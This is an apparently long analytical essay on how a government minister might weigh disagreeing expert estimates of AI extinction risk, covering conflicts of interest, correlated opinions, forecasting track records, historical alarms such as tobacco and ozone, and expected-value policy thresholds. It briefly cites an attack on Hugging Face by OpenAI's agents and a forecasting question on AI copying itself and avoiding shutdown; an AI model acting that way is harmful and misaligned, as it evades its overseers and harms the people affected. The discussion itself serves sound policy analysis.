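An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap could arise because companies fund studies of drugs they expect to do well, but a reader would still be wise to check who funded a study.

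It is clear which answer the sponsor of a drug study wants, but often unclear which answer an AI company wants. An employee who calls the company's systems dangerous also implies that they are powerful, which may attract investors, and could encourage rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. An employee who calls them safe may help the company avoid regulation. Since either answer could be profitable, a minister can't tell from someone's employer whether to adjust that person's estimate up or down.

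People outside the companies have interests too. A safety researcher's grants depend on funders believing that the danger is real, and Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to win funding. He also gives the example of an expert witness regularly hired by defence lawyers, whose reputation depends on giving strong testimony every time. A commentator known for predicting doom, or for mocking such predictions, would likewise disappoint their audience by changing their mind. Such interests can distort even sincere opinions.

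Statements that go against a person's interests deserve more trust, at least as signs of sincerity. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned about the industry's work, he no longer had an employer to please. That makes it more likely that he believes the warning, but he could still be mistaken.

Even people who advise readers on whom to trust may have interests of their own. Hanania's article on the subject carried a paid notice from Mechanize, a company hiring software engineers, and asked applicants to use his links so that he would get credit. He disclosed the arrangement, and it isn't obvious which way it would bias him. Karnofsky also discloses that many of the reports he relies on came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run.

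An expert's interests matter most when the expert gives only a number. If a company publishes the records of an incident, outsiders can examine them whatever its motives.

### When many voices amount to one

Counting the experts on each side can mislead a minister if some of them only repeat what others believe. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to call a danger serious when it is serious as when it isn't. If the minister starts at even odds, the expert's warning should raise her probability that the danger is serious to 75%. A second, equally reliable expert who judged the matter independently would raise it to 90%, but a follower who repeats the first expert would leave it at 75%.

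A follower's agreement with his guru adds evidence only if he would have been more likely to dissent had the guru been wrong. If he agrees in 80% of cases whether the guru is right or wrong, his agreement adds nothing, even though he sometimes dissents. Someone who learned an argument from a colleague can meet the condition by looking for flaws the colleague missed and finding that the argument holds up.

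A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a crowd. If *n* people's estimates have errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 59 safety leaders | 241 language models | 1,489 AI researchers |
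|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 241 | 1,489 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the errors in experts' estimates have a correlation of 0.1, surveying 1,489 researchers gives hardly more information than surveying 59 safety leaders. The correlations in the table are only illustrations, because measuring the actual correlations would require knowing the true risk. But experts' errors are probably correlated, because people who work on AI read many of the same papers, and Karnofsky concedes that the discussion of AI's long-term future is small, homogeneous and insular.

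Language models are probably an extreme case. In November 2026, Kauk questioned 241 models from 33 developers, and their answers agreed on about 10%. That agreement is less impressive than it would be among 241 separate judges, because the models were trained on human writing that may have included the survey question and its published results. If it did, counting the models alongside the researchers could mean counting some of the researchers twice.

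Longer reasoning barely changed the models' estimates. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones, but didn't give higher estimates. More expensive models did give higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so Kauk considers whether they are beginning to understand their own abilities and partly basing their estimates on that. The data don't show this, and newer models may agree only because they share more training data. Developers could test the idea by keeping published estimates out of a model's training data and then asking it for its own. If that model still gave an estimate of 10%, the result would be more interesting, because the model couldn't be repeating a published figure.

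### Who has been right so far

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence about which experts to trust. Few people alive in 2001 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether one happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something others don't.

We can now begin to check the accuracy of the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Of the 172 questions they answered, 38 have been settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores. AI improved faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

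| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts, who also gave the higher estimates of extinction risk, forecast all four results better. Multiplying the four ratios between the groups' probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. That treats the results as independent, but rapid progress in language models probably explains them all. If they count as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by between two and four to one.

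The experts' advantage may not come from understanding AI better, either. On green technology, the domain experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters and less accurate. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts in both subjects may simply expect more from technology than superforecasters do, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

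Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate, and neither group did better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of the long-term risks, including extinction. The more accurate forecasters did not tend to give higher or lower estimates than the less accurate ones, since the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant.

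This is a weak test, because it had only 38 questions, and many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. Even a longer record on ordinary questions couldn't show whether someone overestimates the chance of very rare disasters. But for now, track records give a minister no good reason to prefer either group. Accuracy therefore can't justify excluding the superforecasters to support the minimum-estimate inference, or excluding the worried experts to discount the risk.

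The choice of group also matters less than it seems. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', but estimates from the top and bottom quarters of the AI experts differed by a factor of almost fifty. A minister who trusted only AI experts would still face most of the disagreement.

More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't. Either result would be better evidence about who can predict the arrival of very capable AI than about who can predict whether people will control it.

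## Whether lack of agreement is itself evidence that the risk is low

Someone who can't tell which experts to trust may still take their disagreement as evidence that the risk is low, reasoning that if AI really threatened humanity, most of the people who study it would agree about that by now. Probability theory gives a way to test this argument.

A split among experts is evidence of low risk only if experts are more likely to split when the risk is low than when it is high. The strength of this evidence is measured by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of a split if the risk is low divided by the chance of a split if the risk is high. Someone who learns of the split should divide their odds on a high risk by this ratio.

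Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is serious, which is odds of 1 to 9. If experts are twice as likely to disagree when the risk is low, their disagreement lowers her odds to 1 to 18, or about 5%. If disagreement is equally likely either way, she stays at 10%. To lower her estimate to 0.1%, disagreement would have to be about 111 times as likely when the risk is low. Even if experts always disagreed about harmless technologies, they would have to disagree about dangerous ones less than 1% of the time. And if her 10% came from surveys of experts, it already reflects their disagreement, so she can't count it again.

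The ratio could also be below 1, because most harmless inventions, such as refrigerators, don't divide their experts about human extinction. The table uses invented figures to show how this might work for a minister who starts at 10%.

| What the experts do | Chance if the risk is serious | Chance if it isn't | Minister's new credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly agree that it is serious | 40% | 5% | 47% |
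| Split | 50% | 25% | 18% |
| Mostly agree that it isn't | 10% | 70% | 1.6% |

With these figures, the split raises her credence that the risk is serious, because if it weren't, experts would most likely have agreed that there was little to worry about. Other figures would lower her credence. People who cite the split as reassurance need a reason to think experts would have agreed if the danger were real.

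### Why a real danger might have produced agreement

One such reason is that scientists tend to converge as evidence comes in. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation*, tracked this in networks of citations between papers. As a consensus forms, divisions between groups of papers matter less to the network's structure. They found this pattern both for the claim that smoking causes cancer and for the claim that coffee doesn't.

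Scientists also come to agree that some suspected dangers are harmless, so lasting disagreement is evidence against a danger only if experts recognise real dangers faster than they dismiss false ones. That is plausible for many hazards, because a real danger produces victims, while a worried person can attribute years without victims to luck or to a long delay before the harm appears. Suppose that after ten years experts are still divided over 60% of the false dangers and 30% of the real ones. Lasting disagreement is then twice as likely for a false danger as for a real one, which would lower an initial 10% estimate of the risk to about 5%.

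The argument works less well for AI, because the feared harm comes from systems more capable than today's and there are no early cases of extinction to count. If the decisive evidence hasn't arrived, experts would probably be divided regardless of whether the danger is real. An optimist could reasonably expect warning signs by now, but there have been some, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the optimist would have to explain why they don't count.

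### Disagreement as a sign of an immature field

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the disagreement should worry people. They think experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine works, so the disagreement shows that the field is immature. That would usually be reassuring. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building an atomic bomb, because building one requires understanding it in detail. But AI companies "grow" their systems through training, so they can make them more capable every year without understanding their inner workings. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists setting off larger and larger explosions while still arguing about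 what causes them.

They also contrast AI with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. They think nearly all of its scientists would have said that global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe. By contrast, the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks are divided about AI. Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger.

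The comparison with the Manhattan Project's scientists isn't quite fair. It rests on a guess about what they would have said, not on a poll. The nuclear question is also much easier, because it is only about what would happen if countries fought with weapons designed to destroy cities. An equally easy question about AI would be whether a superintelligent system that set out to kill everyone would be dangerous, and many optimists might say yes. They doubt that anyone will build such a system and lose control of it. The scientists could easily have disagreed about the nuclear equivalent, which is whether countries would ever fight such a war.

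A closer parallel is the physicist Edward Teller's worry in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Like the fear about AI, it was about a technology doing something its makers didn't want. Teller's colleagues could calculate that this was extremely unlikely because they had a theory of the reactions involved. AI researchers have no comparable theory of whether people could control a superintelligent system. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the AI dispute is harder to settle, although their own comparison doesn't show it.

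They don't claim that disagreement proves their case, and they tell readers to judge the arguments themselves. Their point is a good answer to anyone who finds the disagreement reassuring, but it is weaker as evidence of danger, because an immature field can raise false alarms as easily as it can miss dangers.

### Why the experts differ

The likelihood ratio depends on what causes the split. If half the experts had never heard the arguments, or if each side misunderstood the other, the split would be weak evidence about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial study tried to find the cause by bringing worried experts and sceptics together for eight weeks in 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report moderate evidence against both explanations in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The median sceptic put in 80 hours of work and the median worried participant put in 31, and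 each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The groups also mostly agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a severe outcome, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery, within the next thousand years. The worried group put it at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

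Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining gap to differences in worldview. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so they found rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did when humans reached new continents. They also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

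People who start from very different assumptions would probably disagree about AI whether or not it was dangerous. If those assumptions are the main cause of the disagreement, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the disagreement is hardly evidence either way.

The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. Their calm in 2023 therefore partly reflected the lack of such demonstrations, which is itself modest evidence of lower risk. One of the best questions the participants found for narrowing the gap between the sceptics and the other group was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of that gap.

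Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the more informative questions with a finding that would raise a sceptic's estimate from 1% to 3.4% and another that would lower a worried person's from 25% to 6.2%. Those changes correspond to likelihood ratios of about 3.5 and 5. The participants spent weeks looking for events that would change their minds, so it would be strange if the mere fact that experts disagree had a likelihood ratio of 111.

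*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the causes by studying public arguments. It used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The models compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which each pair conflicted. The table covers only *root* disagreements, the ones that would remain if the others were resolved. Disagreements about definitions make up the small remainder.

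| Type of claim | Share of the premises people used | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual (what is true now) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of AI. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure.

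These findings weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the experts disagree about how a machine works, because much of the dispute concerns machines that don't exist yet. They also weaken the inference from disagreement to low risk. Nobody has observed a superintelligent system, so experts could disagree about how one would behave whether it turned out to be safe or lethal.

The analysis is limited because the podcast's host chose the guests, and people may argue in public from premises that aren't their real reasons. A few guests could also account for many of the pairs, because the models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one. But Koçak and colleagues point out that the adversarial study, which used a completely different method, also found that the two sides differ mainly over causes and forecasts rather than values.

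### Tobacco and manufactured doubt

Past disputes show what expert disagreement looked like when the danger was real and when it wasn't. Some of the early doubt about smoking was genuine. In the 1930s the British cancer researcher Sir Ernest Kennaway studied post-mortem certificates, and in 1947 he published results that pointed to cigarettes as a cause of lung cancer. According to *Medicine and the Public*, his results carried little weight because they relied on statistical correlations, which people at the time didn't accept as a proper kind of explanation.

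The tobacco industry paid for much of the later doubt about whether smoking causes lung cancer. American surgeons had linked the two in 1939, and a major study confirmed the link in 1950. In 1954 the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with the public relations executive John W. Hill. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill had persuaded them that funding research to sow doubt would work better than avoiding science. The committee's strategy included promoting researchers who doubted the link. In *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman describe the smoking research of the 1950s as stagnating around old questions.

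US Surgeon General Leroy Burney called heavy smoking a cause of lung cancer in 1957, and a 1964 report from his successor's office publicized the dangers widely. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* recounts that a federal court later found the tobacco industry guilty of a "lengthy, unlawful conspiracy to deceive the American public".

*The science of spin* calls deliberately misrepresenting evidence to promote an agenda *manufactured doubt*, and gives asbestos companies and opioid makers as other examples. When an industry manufactures doubt, expert disagreement can be a sign that the danger is real, because companies have little reason to pay for doubt about a harm that nobody has found. An outsider who took the tobacco dispute as evidence of low risk would have reached the conclusion the industry wanted.

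Tobacco companies funded research that cast doubt on the harms of smoking. The AI dispute looks different, because many of the warnings come from inside AI companies. The tobacco case is a reason to ask who funds people who doubt that AI is dangerous, but not to assume that an AI company does.

### Ozone and the estimates that fell too far

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the first credible warning that CFCs would break down the ozone layer came in 1974. The ozone layer shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light.

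The experts' estimates then rose and fell. In 1976 a US National Research Council report estimated that continued use of CFCs would eventually destroy 7.5% of the ozone. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports that a later panel raised this to 16.5%, while a British government report said that scientists understood ozone depletion too poorly for such estimates to mean much. The American estimate fell to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and to between 2% and 4% in February 1984, according to a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

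That October a British team led by Joe Farman detected a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. The loss was about 30% according to Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole*, and 40% according to NJIT. No one had predicted its size, timing, location or season. It was a seasonal loss in one region, so it isn't directly comparable with the panels' estimates of the global loss. But NASA Earth Observatory describes a later simulation in which CFC emissions kept growing by 3% a year, as they had before governments regulated them in the late 1980s. By 2020, the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone.

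The British report was right that the estimates were unreliable, but people who took that as a reason to relax were wrong, because the estimates had understated the danger. A wide range of estimates can also leave out something important. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that a 1975 US study put the chance of a reactor accident like the one at Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor-year, without allowing for human error. The Three Mile Island accident happened four years later, though one accident can't show which end of the range was closer to the truth.

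### Gene splicing and the alarm that faded

In June 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He worried that the result might cause cancer in people (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists publicly asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

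About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to handle recombinant DNA research. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that they had few data. Some scientists and officials were certain that the research risked disaster, and others argued that it posed no risk at all. The group concluded, over the objections of some prominent participants, that the work should continue under strict guidelines. Berg writes that the people who saw no risk turned out to be right. Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments, and nobody has documented a public health hazard from the technology.

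The early experiments followed the guidelines, so their safety doesn't show what would have happened without them. But many later experiments went far beyond anything the people at Asilomar imagined, which makes it unlikely that the guidelines alone prevented a disaster. Berg's verdict is also more credible because he had called for the pause himself.

Of the disputes described here, this one most resembles the AI dispute. The people raising the alarm were doing the research, the evidence was thin, and opinions ran from no risk to disaster. It is also a reason not to read too much into a field's immaturity, since biologists in 1974 were running powerful new experiments they didn't fully understand. Two differences are that bacteria don't plan and that researchers could test the feared harm in small, contained experiments.

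### An alarm on which most experts agreed

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with flu, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918–19, which killed tens of millions of people. Officials knew of no new flu strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. One theory held that epidemics came every eleven years, which made the next one due in 1977. Another held that deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years.

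Most members of the advisory committee on vaccines wanted to produce a vaccine and immunise the population as soon as possible. One suggested stockpiling it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the committee never seriously discussed the idea in its formal meeting. President Ford decided to immunise the whole country and set aside $135 million for the vaccine. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million Americans had been vaccinated by the time the programme ended, and some died as a result.

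The scientists largely agreed, and they were wrong. Agreement among experts is usually better evidence than a split, but these scientists all relied on the same few past epidemics and loose theories about cycles.

### Why these cases give no base rate

The warnings about smoking and ozone proved correct, while those about gene-splicing and swine flu did not. This even split doesn't mean half of all disputed dangers are real, because the four cases are well-known examples chosen to include both outcomes. Someone who picked only asbestos, lead and tobacco could make every warning look justified.

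Longer lists of past warnings differ on how many were false alarms. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, examined 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971 and judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 weren't. Hansen and Tickner checked 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed only four. But they counted an alarm as false only if a government had acted on it and later evidence showed with high confidence that the danger didn't exist. About a third of the 88 were still unresolved, and another third turned out to be real risks.

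Mazur also found that warnings from normal research at recognised scientific institutions were true more often than warnings from government agents or campaign groups. Heavy publicity made no difference. Warnings about AI come from both researchers and campaigners, so this pattern doesn't settle how far to trust them.

Neither list is enough to estimate the likelihood ratio. Both include only disputes or alarms, so they omit hazards that experts recognised at once and harmless products that nobody worried about. A minister would need to know how often experts disagree about real dangers and how often they disagree about harmless technologies, and nobody has counted either.

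The record of extinction predictions is also biased because no one would be left to record one that came true. Survivors would therefore see the unbroken run of failures that people often cite, whether such warnings were nearly always baseless or sometimes only narrowly wrong.

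## Whether governments should wait for experts to agree

A minister can think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still spend money to prevent one, just as people who don't expect a fire buy smoke alarms. She can also think a catastrophe fairly likely and reject a particular law because it wouldn't help. So experts who disagree about the size of the risk may still be able to agree on some of the measures against it.

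### Measures that pay at 1% and measures that don't

Under the *expected-value rule*, a government should take a measure if the reduction in the probability of a harm, multiplied by the loss the harm would cause, is greater than the measure's cost. If a measure removes a share *f* of a risk *p*, the loss is *L* and the cost is *C*, the government should act when:

f × p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / (f × L)

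The last expression is a threshold for *p*. Experts who disagree about *p* can still agree about the measure if their estimates all fall on the same side of the threshold.

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so the deaths of all 340 million Americans would count as a loss of $3,400 trillion. Suppose the government is considering two measures, whose costs and effects are invented here. A programme of independent testing costs $10 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk. A long halt to AI development removes half of the risk but costs $50 trillion in lost growth and delayed medicines.

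| Measure | Benefit if the risk is 1% | Benefit if the risk is 20% | Cost | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing programme | $0.34 trillion | $6.8 trillion | $0.01 trillion | 0.03% |
| Long halt | $17 trillion | $340 trillion | $50 trillion | 3% |

An expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and one who puts it at 20% should both support the testing, but only the second should support the halt. The testing is worthwhile even at 0.12%, the sceptics' estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial study, but not at LeCun's 0.01%.

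These thresholds depend on the dollar value placed on a life. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about attempts to stop a particle collider through the courts, criticises the legal scholar Richard Posner for putting the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. Posner valued each life at $50,000 and doubled the total as a crude allowance for future generations. The article suggests that $35,000 a life would be just as meaningful. At $50,000 a life, the testing programme would be worth its cost only if the risk were above about 6%, so the value placed on a life can matter as much as the probability. But the article also reports that workers value their own lives at around $5 million, much closer to the figure US agencies use.

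In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the rule to public spending. He reasons that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's yearly output per person, about $85,000. He concludes that in most of his scenarios the US should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even counting only the benefits to people alive today. The exceptions are scenarios where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

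Jones's March 2025 draft may overstate the case. In its baseline, spending a full year's GDP would cut a 1% risk by a quarter. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, but it would cost $85,000. Yet Jones recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. He seems to compare the benefit with the cost of one year's spending, although people would pay that cost for ten years.

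The testing programme in the example avoids this problem only because it removes roughly a hundred times as much risk per dollar as Jones assumes. The first projects in a neglected field may be that effective, but nobody has measured how much risk any of them removes.

### How much danger the growth is worth

The $50 trillion cost of the halt was also an assumption. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what the growth would be worth to a *benevolent social planner*, an imaginary decision-maker who wants what is best for humanity. If the planner refuses advanced AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. If she accepts it, there is a probability *p* that AI takes over and kills everyone at once. Otherwise, in their baseline, consumption grows by 30% a year. Let W₀ be the value of the ordinary future and W₁ the value of the fast-growing one, with extinction worth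 zero. She is indifferent between them when:

(1 − p) × W₁ = W₀, which gives p = 1 − W₀ / W₁

In the baseline she accepts a risk of at most 0.28%, because decades of explosive growth are worth only about 0.28% more to her than ordinary growth. The difference is small because extra consumption matters less as people get richer. In the baseline, each doubling of consumption adds 71% as much wellbeing as the doubling before, so total wellbeing approaches a ceiling, and ordinary growth gets close to it too. The result changes enormously with how fast the benefit of extra consumption diminishes.

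| Wellbeing added by each doubling of consumption | Highest risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| The same as the doubling before | 45% |
| 71% of the doubling before (baseline) | 0.28% |
| Half of the doubling before | 0.001% |

The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% in the 2022 tournament is above the baseline limit. That estimate allows for the possibility that AI never takes over, so the implied risk if it does take over must be at least as high. But under the assumption in the first row, a planner who accepted the AI researchers' median estimate of 10% would go ahead.

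The highest and lowest limits differ by a factor of about 40,000, while the two groups' risk estimates in the adversarial study differed by a factor of about 170. Two ministers who agreed on the risk could therefore still disagree about whether to build the technology, and a survey of AI experts would not settle their disagreement.

There would be less reason to disagree about safety research. Growiec and Prettner calculate that even the planner who would accept a 45% risk would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk. They caution that their formula uses one number for both how people spread consumption over time and how much risk they tolerate, though the two may differ.

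The benefits might also include longer lives. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers AI that raises growth to 10% a year. He finds that people would accept a one-time extinction risk of 33% if each doubling of consumption were worth the same to them, but 2% or less if each doubling were worth much less than the last. If AI also halved death rates, people in the second case would accept about 25%. He reasons that people care only about their total risk of dying, whether from AI or from a disease such as cancer. Anyone who also cares whether humanity survives should accept less risk.

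### Restricting freedom on disputed grounds

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on such calculations. They argue that a government must be able to justify its use of power to the people it affects, and that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". This justification matters most when a policy imposes heavy and unequal burdens.

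Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. Suppose an official orders a university laboratory that depends on such models to stop using them because researchers put the risk at 18% on average. If the laboratory asks where the 18% comes from, the official can only point to survey answers. Even the prospect of stricter rules can discourage innovation. The economist Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible.

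The reply is that letting companies continue also imposes a disputed risk. Someone who reasonably puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% hasn't agreed to take that risk, and the belief that the risk is low enough to impose on her is just as controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state acts against people when it restricts them but not when it does nothing. But preventing some people from endangering others is one of the oldest reasons for limiting freedom.

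A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, imagined a spaceship of giant aliens landing. Nobody would have data to estimate the danger, but people would expect their government to keep the aliens away from the public until it understood them better.

So the legitimacy argument doesn't show that inaction is neutral. It is strongest against measures that place heavy burdens on a few people for an uncertain benefit to everyone, and it hardly applies to measures that restrict no one, such as funding research or hiring scientists to test AI systems.

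### Pascal's wager and the 1% estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about the consequences of expected-value reasoning. Some people count extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it prevents all future lives. Suppose the future could contain ten million billion people. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 10,000 lives, and governments would have to take seriously almost any story that ended in extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to compare this to Pascal's wager.

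Regulators of dams and reactors act on probabilities far smaller than 1%, so a 1% risk to people now alive is not tiny. The loss would be large but finite.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that, with billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk estimate would mean raising spending by orders of magnitude and considering "draconian measures such as stopping AI development". But they object that no sound method produced the 1%, and the comparison with Pascal doesn't strengthen that objection.

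A 1% risk doesn't automatically justify a halt either. In the example above, a halt wasn't worthwhile at that level, so someone who fears draconian measures can accept the estimate and still oppose a halt.

### Who has to justify their estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, so they examine why estimates of the risk might be too high and set aside why they might be too low. They say low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone used them to argue for restrictions.

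But looking for errors in only one direction is a poor way to make an estimate, whichever side has the burden of proof. If a customs officer reweighs only the parcels that seem too heavy, her records will understate the average weight. Governments also rely on low estimates when they decide to leave companies alone, and the public bears the consequences if those estimates are wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of AI Snake Oil asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Requiring companies to report accidents would probably do some good at any level of risk, but on its own it would be far too little if the risk were 20%.

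Another reader pointed out that preparing for one possibility can make things worse if a different one occurs. By choosing which to prepare for, a government therefore reveals how likely it thinks each is, even if it refuses to give a number.

### Deciding with a range instead of a number

A minister who doesn't want to settle on one probability can keep the whole range from 1% to 20%. The table shows the expected loss in trillions of dollars for each option in the earlier example, including the cost of the measure.

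| Option | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 34 | 680 |
| Testing programme | 33.7 | 673.2 |
| Long halt | 67 | 390 |

Under a *worst-case rule*, she compares the options at their worst and picks the least bad, which is the halt at 390. The number of experts at each end doesn't affect her choice, so she would still choose the halt if 99 out of 100 said 1% and one said 20%.

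A *weighted rule* judges each option by a weighted average of its worst and best cases. Here the halt is the better choice if the worst case gets more than about 11% of the weight. That is equivalent to believing that the risk is above 3%, so choosing the weight amounts to choosing a probability after all.

Under a *unanimity rule*, the minister takes a measure only if it beats doing nothing at every value in the range. The testing programme passes, while the halt fails at 1%. But doing nothing doesn't beat the halt at every value either, so the rule doesn't settle which is better. In practice this favours the default, which at present is that companies keep building.

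All these rules depend on whose estimates the range includes. If it includes LeCun's 0.01%, the testing programme no longer passes the unanimity rule, because its benefit would be only $3.4 billion. If it includes Yampolskiy's 99.9%, the minister would have to plan for near-certain catastrophe under the worst-case rule.

The effect of a measure is uncertain too. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI would probably increase the risk. If a halt might raise a 20% risk to 22%, its worst case becomes 798, and a minister following the worst-case rule would choose the testing programme instead. The rule leads to a halt only if the minister is sure that it wouldn't increase the risk.

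### What waiting can teach

Waiting for experts to agree makes sense if it would produce information that improves the decision. Suppose the minister must choose between the testing programme and the halt, and thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. The halt has the lower expected loss, at $228.5 trillion. If a year of research could establish which estimate was right, she could halt only if it was 20%, and the expected loss would fall to about $212 trillion. The difference, about $17 trillion, is the *value of information*.

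She gets that benefit only if she can still act when the year is over. By then, AI might have advanced too far for a halt to work. If she thinks the chance of this is above about 12%, she should halt at once, because the expected loss from waiting is greater than the expected benefit of learning more.

Irreversibility can also be a reason not to halt AI development, since a country that closes its AI industry may not be able to rebuild it. A short pause that the government can lift leaves it free to continue or stop development later, at a lower economic cost than a permanent halt.

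The testing programme is worth running whether the risk is 1% or 20%, so learning where the risk falls between those figures would not change the decision. Waiting to find out would only delay the benefit.

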